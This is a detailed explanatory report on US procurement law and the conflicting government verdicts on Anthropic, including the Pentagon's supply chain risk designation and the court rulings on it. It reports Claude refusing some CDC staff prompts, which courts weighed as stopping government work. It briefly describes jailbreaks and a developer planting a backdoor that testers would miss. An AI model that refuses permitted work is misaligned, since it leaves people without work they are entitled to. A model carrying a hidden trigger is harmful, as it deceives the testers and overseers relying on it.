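# Conflicting government judgments about whether an AI developer is trustworthy

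## What does it mean for a government to trust an AI developer?

Before a government agency buys artificial intelligence from a private company, an official has to decide whether the company and its product are acceptable. This verdict on the supplier may take the form of a ban, a clearance, a certificate or a test result. Many offices issue such verdicts under different laws and for different purposes, and they often conflict, sometimes between allied countries or between two departments of the same government.

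In September 2026 the clash was inside the US administration. A journalist asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whether he trusted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Lutnick answered, "We trust Anthropic," and gave the reason, "They've done what we asked." Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, reported his reply on the news site Axios on 2 September. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, posted on X that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the post as evidence of a split. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) In US procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone could tamper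 with a product to spy on, disable or alter the system that uses it. A designation is a formal finding that a named supplier poses that risk, and it lets an agency exclude the supplier.

It is less clear how far the two men disagreed. *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧，五角大楼：仍将其列为供应链风险*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that their departments had fallen out with Anthropic over separate matters. Commerce had restricted exports of two models, Mythos and Fable, because officials feared that attackers could "jailbreak" them (trick them into ignoring their safety restrictions) and use them for hacking. Lutnick worked on the problem with an Anthropic co-founder, Tom Brown, and the department lifted the export restrictions at the end of June. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's usage policy, the contractual list of things customers may not do with a model, which ruled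 out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both men could therefore have had their facts right even though Lutnick was satisfied and Michael was not.

### Four questions behind one word

An official who calls a developer trustworthy, or declines to, may be answering any of these questions:

- Is the company under a hostile state's control? European governments have asked this about Huawei, the Chinese maker of mobile network equipment.
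- Is the product secure against tampering and data leaks? US officials checked Claude for this in 2025 before clearing it for sensitive unclassified data.
- Will the supplier keep serving the buyer on the buyer's terms? This was the Pentagon's doubt about Anthropic.
- Does the model itself behave safely? The fear that attackers would jailbreak Mythos and Fable belongs here.

Whether a hostile state could control a supplier depends more on ownership and law than on engineering. In the EU's 2019 assessment of risks to 5G networks, the European Commission made the likelihood of interference from a non-EU country part of a supplier's risk profile. ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, likewise lists legal obligations and judicial constraints among the factors to weigh. Even if an inspector found nothing wrong with a supplier's code, a foreign government might later compel the company to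 change it. American designations usually rest on the same concern. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the label more often goes to firms with suspected links to hostile governments. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the law was aimed at hostile nations and other bad actors and could not sensibly cover an American company without such ties, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association.

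Engineers can contribute most on the question of security. FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services as secure enough for federal data, and in June 2025 Claude received its High authorisation, along with the matching Pentagon levels. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these as the highest levels for unclassified data. Such certification covers who can access the system and its data, not whether the supplier and the customer will still have a working relationship in a year.

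An honest company can fail the question about the buyer's terms. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which would let it use a model for every legal purpose regardless of the developer's usage policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and openly kept two. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued the buyer's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that when a supplier of something essential to a mission keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure what they have. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, replied in effect that stubborn bargaining does not make a supplier an adversary, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. The two positions can be reconciled, since doubt about terms is a good reason to choose another vendor. Most of the legal argument has been about whether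 it is also a reason to declare the vendor a danger to national security.

A developer's good intentions do not guarantee that its model will behave safely. Models can act in ways their makers did not intend or reproduce mistakes from their training data, and the danger grows when a model carries out tasks with little human supervision. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic was the side that doubted the model. Amodei told officials that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because it refused to allow that use.

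In practice these questions overlap. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its staff's prompts. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. A public health scientist would see a refusal to discuss dangerous pathogens, for example, as a product failure, while the people who trained the model would see it as safe behaviour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), however, counted occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks as support for the Pentagon's decision to exclude it.

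### Who can change a model, and when

Much of the argument over security and over terms depends on a few facts about how AI models work.

A large language model such as Claude consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and ordinary software that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns a user's prompt into a response. They are set during training, when the developer's computers feed the model huge amounts of text and other examples, compare its output with what the developer wants, and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand or can reliably read them off the weights afterwards, which is why officials and judges call such a model a "black box". Deployment means putting the trained model into use by copying its weights onto the machines that will answer users.

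Developers can restrict a model at several points, which matter because different people control them. During training, Anthropic teaches Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and more generally to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. These dispositions are part of the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. Separate programs can monitor the model's traffic and intervene when they detect harmful activity. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on Pentagon systems.

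Who can change a deployed model depends largely on whose computers it runs on. The developer of a consumer chatbot usually controls or rents the servers and can replace the model overnight. Claude Gov is the version of Claude for national security customers. According to evidence that the government did not rebut before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic hands this model over to the Pentagon or a contractor. From then on, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. The model does not drift or learn during use, and nobody can patch it. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one entirely.

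Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. After the evidence about access was in, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" the next version before delivering it. This narrower fear has some basis, since a developer could in principle train a backdoor into a model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and a tester who never used the trigger would see nothing wrong. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each new Claude model before it goes into service, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing the results with baselines and with human answers. Lin observed that the Pentagon's file contained no discussion of why this testing would be inadequate.

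Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington thought it hardly mattered whether one looked at the model in use or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, since AI changes so much in that time. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI, combined with the government's lack of trust in the vendor, might be justification enough. Trust in a company probably matters even when the buyer can run tests because the buyer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and so has to judge the people who will train it.

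But this reasoning applies to every AI developer, and to many ordinary software firms whose updates could contain something unwanted. The government conceded in California that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other black box model. An official who singles out one supplier needs a specific reason to expect bad conduct from it.

A government has to trust a developer in fewer ways when the model's weights are public. Anyone can download many of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines, where DeepSeek can't change them or see the prompts. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to the company and gets whichever version it is running that day. A government could therefore sensibly ban the app but let its researchers use the weights, although a downloaded model may still contain a backdoor or unwanted behavior from training.

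### The kinds of verdict

Governments have several instruments for expressing approval or disapproval, and they differ a good deal in reach.

| Verdict | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on purchase | An agency head, a legislature or a president | The agencies it covers and, for work within its scope, their contractors |
| Debarment | A contracting agency, after notice and a chance to answer | Federal agencies generally, and contractors choosing larger subcontractors |
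| Security clearance | For US defence work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Lets the company do classified work; obliges nobody to hire it |
| Cloud certification such as FedRAMP | The programme and the agencies that authorise the service | Lets agencies place data on the service up to a set sensitivity; obliges nobody to buy |
| Model test | A testing body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, or the buyer | Nobody, unless a buyer or regulator makes a pass compulsory |
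| App block | An agency's management, or a national regulator | The agency's staff and devices, or app stores and users across a country |
| Export restriction | In the US, the Commerce Department | The developer, in dealing with foreign customers |

Government measures described with the same word can differ greatly in scope. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national security systems, but this power does not extend to other agencies or to a contractor's unrelated business. Section 4713 of Title 41 gives the heads of federal agencies a broader power. Debarment is the usual measure against a contractor that has, for example, committed fraud. It reaches further down the supply chain, because federal rules generally stop contractors from giving a debarred firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for an off-the-shelf product or there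 is a compelling reason. An app block can be as simple as a firewall setting. When President Trump told every agency in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block its tools on the department's network.

Export restrictions are an unusual case because a government may restrict a product it admires out of concern about who else might get it. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department ended its limits on the two Anthropic models after reviewing the national security concerns. That decision cleared the models for wider access but did not settle whether the Pentagon should buy them.

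An agency can turn down a cleared and certified supplier without contradicting the earlier findings. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and FedRAMP authorisation by a separate route, but neither obliged any agency to use Claude. An agency that declines contradicts an earlier finding only if it also says that the supplier is unsafe in the respect that the clearance or certificate covered.

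### When two verdicts really contradict each other

Two officials can reach different verdicts on the same developer without either being wrong, because they may be answering different questions or considering different uses. A model good enough to summarise reports may be nowhere near good enough to pick targets, and a commercial version that refuses too many of a disease laboratory's requests may work well for a tax office.

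Agencies may also have different evidence. One may hold intelligence that another has never seen, or may be deciding later. The Pentagon's clearance of Anthropic and its later designation of the company could both have been right if something relevant had changed in between. Michael claimed in his memorandum that the risk had grown during the contract negotiations, but Lin found very little in the file to support this. AI developers also keep replacing their models, and a test result applies only to the version tested. A buyer who relies on an old result after the developer has trained a replacement is relying on something closer to the developer's reputation.

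Finally, two governments can agree about how likely a harm is but differ in their tolerance of risk. The United States pressed its allies to ban Huawei. British officials kept the company out of critical networks and set up a centre to examine its equipment, and Germany in 2019 chose technical evaluations for all vendors over a ban, according to contributors to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China. Whether the Germans were rash or the Americans heavy-handed is a dispute about policy that further inspection of the equipment would not resolve.

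Two judgments truly contradict each other when they give opposite answers to the same question, about the same product in the same use, on the same evidence. Different tolerance for risk is a legitimate reason for sovereign countries to disagree, but mostly not for two officials applying the same statute, because the statute is supposed to set how much risk is acceptable for both.

The test works only when officials give reasons, and they often give few. In the California case, the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum. If an agency announces a ban but keeps its reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it knows something other agencies don't or has misjudged the same facts.

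By this standard, Lutnick and Michael did not quite contradict each other. Lutnick trusted Anthropic because it had done what Commerce asked, which was to provide a remedy for jailbreaks. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove two contractual limits, and the company had not done so. But if Lutnick meant that Anthropic could be relied on never to sabotage a model, he directly contradicted the Pentagon, whose lawyers told the California court that they could not trust the company with the integrity of its models. His brief answer does not make clear which he meant.

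The court rulings on Anthropic come much closer to a direct conflict. Both concerned a determination that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made on 3 March 2026. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. The judges were applying different statutes, however, and they disagreed about what a supply chain risk is. The appeals court majority, as quoted by CCIA, looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier's open insistence on its own terms could count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the term to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which is much closer to Lin's reading of the other statute.

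## Which US laws let the government exclude a supplier as a security risk?

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, Section 3252 and Section 4713, and the two court rulings on the company concern these statutes. The government can also exclude suppliers through orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), through two laws aimed at Chinese companies, and through ordinary debarment. All of these are rules about government buying, and most of them don't restrict how a contractor spends its own money.

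### Section 3252 and Section 4713 side by side

Section 3252 is the older power. Congress passed its first version in 2010, as Section 806 of the annual defence act, and made it permanent in 2018. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress was worried that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

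Section 4713 is part of FASCSA, which Congress passed in December 2018 as Title II of the *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act*. It gives agencies outside the Pentagon a similar power and covers a much wider range of products.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting the Pentagon's national security systems | Protecting information technology across the executive branch |
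| Who decides | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency, including the Pentagon and NASA |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which acts count | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or anything else that would "subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or anything else that would "manipulate" the product |
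| What it covers | National security systems and the information technology bought for them | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services and products with embedded software |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None | Yes, with 30 days to answer |
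| Notice to Congress | Before the exclusion | Before the exclusion, unless the matter is urgent |
| Urgency exception | None | Yes |
| Court review | No court named | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

The definitions look alike but could produce different results. Section 3252, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, refers to an adversary without explaining who counts as one. Section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) uses the phrase "any person", which would clearly cover a disgruntled engineer at a friendly company. Suppose an American developer openly announced that its next model would refuse to help with drone targeting. It would be hard to call this subversion, which suggests something hidden or hostile, but calling it manipulation is at least arguable. The two courts that ruled on Anthropic disagreed partly over this wording.

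Both powers apply only within a purchase. An official may exclude a supplier from a competition, or stop a contractor from hiring it as a subcontractor, where the tender or contract includes a requirement about supply chain risk. Section 4713 goes a little further by letting an agency find on supply chain grounds that a supplier is not "responsible", the general test every federal contractor must pass. It also lets the council that writes federal procurement rules add other categories of purchase.

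A supplier learns much more in advance under Section 4713 than under Section 3252. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend the exclusion. The agency tells the supplier about the recommendation and, as far as security allows, the information behind it. The supplier has 30 days to object, and the agency head must consider any objection. The supplier has no such opportunity under Section 3252. Judge Lin supposed that Congress left it out because most hostile adversaries would be foreigners without a constitutional right to a hearing. Companies bidding for sensitive systems get only a general warning, in the standard clause *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), that the government may consider non-public intelligence about them and their suppliers.

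Section 4713 has an exception for urgent national security interests. An agency head who finds such an interest can decide to exclude a supplier before notifying it, and can carry out the exclusion within 60 days of the decision. The agency must still notify the supplier as soon as practicable, consider its response and change the decision if the response warrants it. It must also inform Congress within seven days of the exclusion. Section 3252 has no equivalent exception, so the Pentagon must notify Congress before excluding a supplier under that section, even in urgent cases.

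Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over Section 4713 cases. The court must overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's powers, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record. The government may show classified evidence to the judges alone. Section 3252 doesn't specify a court, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in a California district court, which left it with separate cases in California and Washington, D.C. If the Pentagon formally restricts disclosure of its reasons for a Section 3252 exclusion, losing bidders cannot contest the exclusion through a bid protest, their normal remedy.

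Agency heads must review their Section 4713 exclusions every year, and their power to impose them expires at the end of 2033. Section 3252 requires no review and has no expiry date. Hegseth's letter to Anthropic under Section 3252 made the exclusion permanent but gave the company 30 days to appeal.

### How the Pentagon makes a Section 3252 designation

The statute requires consultation, a written determination and a notice to Congress. The Pentagon's procurement regulation, known as DFARS, adds a risk assessment and a joint recommendation in *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*. The whole sequence runs as follows:

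1. The secretary consults procurement staff or other relevant officials in the department.
2. The under secretary for intelligence assesses the risk. This official is probably the best placed to know whether, for example, a foreign spy service has been recruiting a supplier's staff.
3. The under secretary for acquisition and the department's chief information officer use that assessment to recommend jointly that there is a "significant" supply chain risk to a national security system.
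4. The secretary makes a written determination, with the agreement of the under secretary for acquisition, that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A secretary who wants to withhold the reasons must also find that disclosing them would be the greater danger to national security.
5. The secretary notifies the relevant committees of Congress. The notice has to summarise the risk assessment, name the less intrusive measures that the department considered and explain why they were not reasonably available.

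The Pentagon may exclude the supplier only after that. A rule in the Federal Register (2013), issued soon after the power was created, already required a joint recommendation for exclusions under Section 806.

The statute does not list any less intrusive measures. For an AI model, they might include testing each new version before use, staying with an older version that has passed its tests, or letting the contract run out. Whether a measure is "reasonably available" will often depend on how soon the Pentagon needs the product and how many other companies can supply it.

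In Anthropic's case the paperwork did not follow this sequence. The joint recommendation cited a risk analysis by the chief information officer, although the regulation assigns that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The attached memorandum came from Emil Michael, who is responsible for research and engineering. Hegseth wrote to Congress, but nothing in the file, including his letters, described a less intrusive measure that the department had considered. That omission matters because this is the step at which the Pentagon has to explain why buying from another company would not be enough. The government conceded procedural errors, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that they were not harmless.

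The energy secretary has a similar power over national security systems, nuclear weapons and related items. Under *Title 10, §6327* of the U.S. Code, the secretary can also bar awards to a risky supplier for up to two years.

### FASCSA orders

A Section 4713 exclusion applies to one agency's purchases. For wider bans, FASCSA created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which includes officials from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Commerce, the intelligence director's office and the White House budget office. The Council can recommend an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying a product, or a removal order, which requires them to remove it from their systems. It must explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough, and the supplier again has 30 days to object. Where practicable, the Council also describes steps the supplier could take to have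 the recommendation withdrawn. Neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 requires an agency to give a supplier this option.

No single official can turn a recommendation into a government-wide ban. The U.S. Code divides the decision among three:

- The homeland security secretary issues orders for civilian agencies.
- The defense secretary issues them for the Pentagon and for most national security systems.
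- The director of national intelligence issues them for the intelligence agencies and for systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence.

A ban covers the whole government only if all three order it. Any of them may decline to follow the recommendation, so they can reach conflicting verdicts even under a law that Congress passed to coordinate agencies.

The first public order was against Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and cybersecurity software. The director of national intelligence issued it on 15 September 2025 for the intelligence agencies, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*, a client alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein (2025). The order contained no public explanation, only a reference to what the government had told Acronis privately. Three days later the General Services Administration, which runs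 purchasing catalogues for the whole government, announced that it had removed Acronis from its online store. Many civilian agencies therefore lost their easiest way to buy the software before any order applied to them.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed its own order against Acronis on 31 July 2026 and published it on 30 October. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, so the deadline passed a month before publication. For more than ten months, intelligence agencies were under orders to remove software that civilian agencies could lawfully keep. DHS did give a reason, according to *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (Wiley Rein, 2026): Acronis tools have "root" access to customers' systems, which means almost complete control over them. *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) traced the decision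 to federal concern, over several administrations, about the company's Russian ties.

DHS signed an order against DeepSeek a week before it signed the Acronis order. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) listed the department's concerns, which included the transfer of data to servers in China and possible malware. DHS needed such reasons because FASCSA forbids an order based solely on foreign ownership. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), the ban extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That could well include an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's public weights on American servers. Such a product would not have to send data to China, but the concern about hidden behaviour in the model would remain. The order does not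 apply to national security systems, which are under the authority of the other two officials.

Contractors must also follow these orders. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) noted that the Acronis ban applied to supplies for any agency subject to the order or that had chosen to adopt it. Under the standard contract clause, a contractor may not supply the banned product or use it to perform work that the order covers. It must make reasonable inquiries about its subcontractors at every tier and, if it finds the product, report to the government within three business days. DHS orders apply to civilian contracts issued after the order becomes public, and to older contracts only if the agency amends them.

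### Section 889 and the Section 1260H list

Congress itself named the suppliers in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The section covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It covers equipment from the last three only when used for purposes such as public safety and the security of government buildings. After consulting the director of national intelligence or the head of the FBI, the defense secretary can add equipment from other companies that the secretary reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.

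Since August 2019, Section 889 has stopped agencies from buying this equipment. Since August 2020, it has also stopped them from signing contracts with companies that use it as a substantial or essential part of any system, with some exceptions. The company's use counts even if it has nothing to do with federal work, so a firm that supplies boots to the Army could lose its eligibility because of the cameras in its warehouse. The rule is unusually broad, but it is still about using particular equipment, so the firm may continue to sell boots to Huawei.

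Section 1260H of the defence act for the 2021 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. These include companies controlled by China's armed forces and companies that contribute to the country's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Listing depends on the company more than on any product, so the Pentagon need not find that anyone might tamper with what the company sells. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, best known for games and messaging, and the battery maker CATL.

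For its first few years the list was mainly a public warning. Congress then added a purchasing ban in the defence act for the 2024 fiscal year. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods and services through other firms either, although components are exempt. The ban applies only to the Pentagon, so a civilian agency can still buy from a listed company unless another rule prevents it. Several companies have sued over their listing.

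### Debarment

Debarment addresses a different concern, whether a contractor is honest and competent enough for the government to do business with. The usual grounds include fraud, bribery and serious failure to perform earlier contracts. Refusing a contract term is not among them, but the government can also debar a company for any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on whether it is responsible now.

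An agency that proposes to debar a company has to give its reasons, and the company has 30 days to respond, though it generally cannot win new contracts in the meantime. A debarment normally lasts no more than three years. One agency's debarment applies across the executive branch, unlike a designation under Section 3252 or Section 4713. A company accused of padding its invoices therefore has more procedural protection than one the Pentagon designates under Section 3252, but debarment would cut it off from more government customers.

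A contractor might reasonably argue that an ordinary subscription to a commercial chatbot falls under the exception for off-the-shelf products, and that the contractor may therefore keep buying subscriptions from a debarred developer. The argument would be much weaker for a special government model like Claude Gov.

### One contractor, four uses

A contractor might use one American developer's AI model to help guide a missile, draft personnel paperwork for a Pentagon office, sort letters from the public for the Department of Agriculture, and calculate its own staff's pay. The government could bar the model from these uses as follows, assuming that the contracts contain the necessary clauses and that officials make the required findings.

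| Use of the model | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | FASCSA order | Debarment of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance | Yes | Yes, by the defense secretary | Yes, by the defense secretary | Yes, for larger subcontracts |
| Pentagon personnel paperwork | Normally no | Yes, by the defense secretary | Yes, by the defense secretary | Yes, for larger subcontracts |
| Letters to the Department of Agriculture | No | Yes, by the agriculture secretary | Yes, by the homeland security secretary | Yes, for larger subcontracts |
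| The contractor's own payroll | No | Normally no | No | No |

Section 3252 clearly covers equipment in a missile, because DFARS counts equipment that is an integral part of a weapon as a national security system. The same regulation leaves out routine administrative and business systems, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. A personnel system would come under Section 3252 only if it qualified for another reason, such as holding classified information at all times. The Pentagon could still exclude an AI model from its offices under Section 4713, or stop using it, as any customer may. On 5 March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, which went well beyond the systems that Section 3252 covers.

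The Pentagon has no authority over the Agriculture contract. It can warn other agencies about a supplier, but they make their own decisions. When one agency buys something for another, the U.S. Code leaves them to settle in their agreement which one is responsible for assessing the supply chain risk. The agriculture secretary could consider the same model and Pentagon warning and decide that a mistake in sorting letters was a tolerable risk.

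A FASCSA order generally would not cover software that a contractor chooses for its own payroll, because the order applies only to products that the contractor supplies to the government or uses to perform a government contract. But Section 4713 also covers the processing of controlled unclassified information, government data that is sensitive but not secret, even on a private company's system. A contractor that kept such data on the same system as its payroll might bring that system under the agency's authority. Section 889 would apply if the payroll office used a Huawei telephone exchange, but neither it nor the Section 1260H list covers an American developer's AI model.

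None of these procurement powers lets the government forbid a contractor from having dealings with the developer that don't involve using the model, such as renting it servers or owning its shares. Yet on 27 February 2026 Hegseth posted on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a secondary boycott and found nothing in Section 3252 to authorise it. By then the government's own lawyers were describing the legal effect of the designation as exclusion from procurements involving national security systems. To ban all dealings with a company, officials would need a power outside procurement law, such as economic sanctions, and the main sanctions statute requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad.

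## How did the US government come to hold opposite views of Anthropic?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Until that week, the government's file on the company contained no supply chain concern from any agency. Within days, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under both Section 3252 and Section 4713. Most of what is known about the change comes from documents the government produced in the California case and from Judge Lin's account of them. She ruled for Anthropic, but the government disputed few of the facts she set out.

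### Two years of approval

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. The FedRAMP High authorisation and the matching Pentagon cloud approvals came that June. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. In August the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the federal courts.

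The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited the two uses that later caused the break: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire on it without a person deciding. The policy was otherwise looser than the one for commercial customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Both restrictions were in force when the Pentagon's security agency finished 18 months of vetting and gave Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance. Pentagon officials called Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the D.C. Circuit.

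### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract term permitting any lawful use, and Anthropic conceded everything except the two restrictions. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

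Amodei objected partly because he did not think Claude was reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake might kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with huge amounts of information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. He also said several times that Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

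On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. His memorandum included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order presumably left Michael little room to compromise. By then, both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and journalists quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

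Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead take Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential to national security.

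Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted his order on Truth Social, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company. He accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months and that his decision was final.

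Michael finished his supporting memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. On 3 March two senior officials recommended the designation and Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes. His notice under Section 4713, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, gave no factual basis for the decision. The company did not see Michael's memorandum until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Hegseth had used the statute's urgency exception to skip the usual notice period. According to Anthropic, he stated in one sentence that the matter was urgent and did not explain why.

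The file includes one slightly older document, a vendor's "due diligence" report on Anthropic dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth threatened the designation. Lin found no evidence in the report of the risks that Michael later described.

### How the civilian agencies followed

Many agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude for its staff. Someone at the State Department gave instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with the reason given as "Per POTUS" (the president). The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was dropping Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's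 nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a rival model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The agencies were carrying out the president's order, so their removals of Claude should not be counted as a dozen separate verdicts on Anthropic. The government's file contained no supply chain concerns raised by the agencies themselves. GSA had arranged to offer Claude to the whole government six months before it withdrew the models, and it did not claim to have found a fault in that time. In court, the government's lawyers played the removals down as "internal IT housekeeping".

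The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Another five, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken steps to comply but had not clearly reached a final decision. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of action by four others, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.

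### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in his four-page memorandum and added to it in court declarations on 17 and 24 March. He wrote in the memorandum that the risk had grown during the negotiations from a "potentially manageable" business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat".

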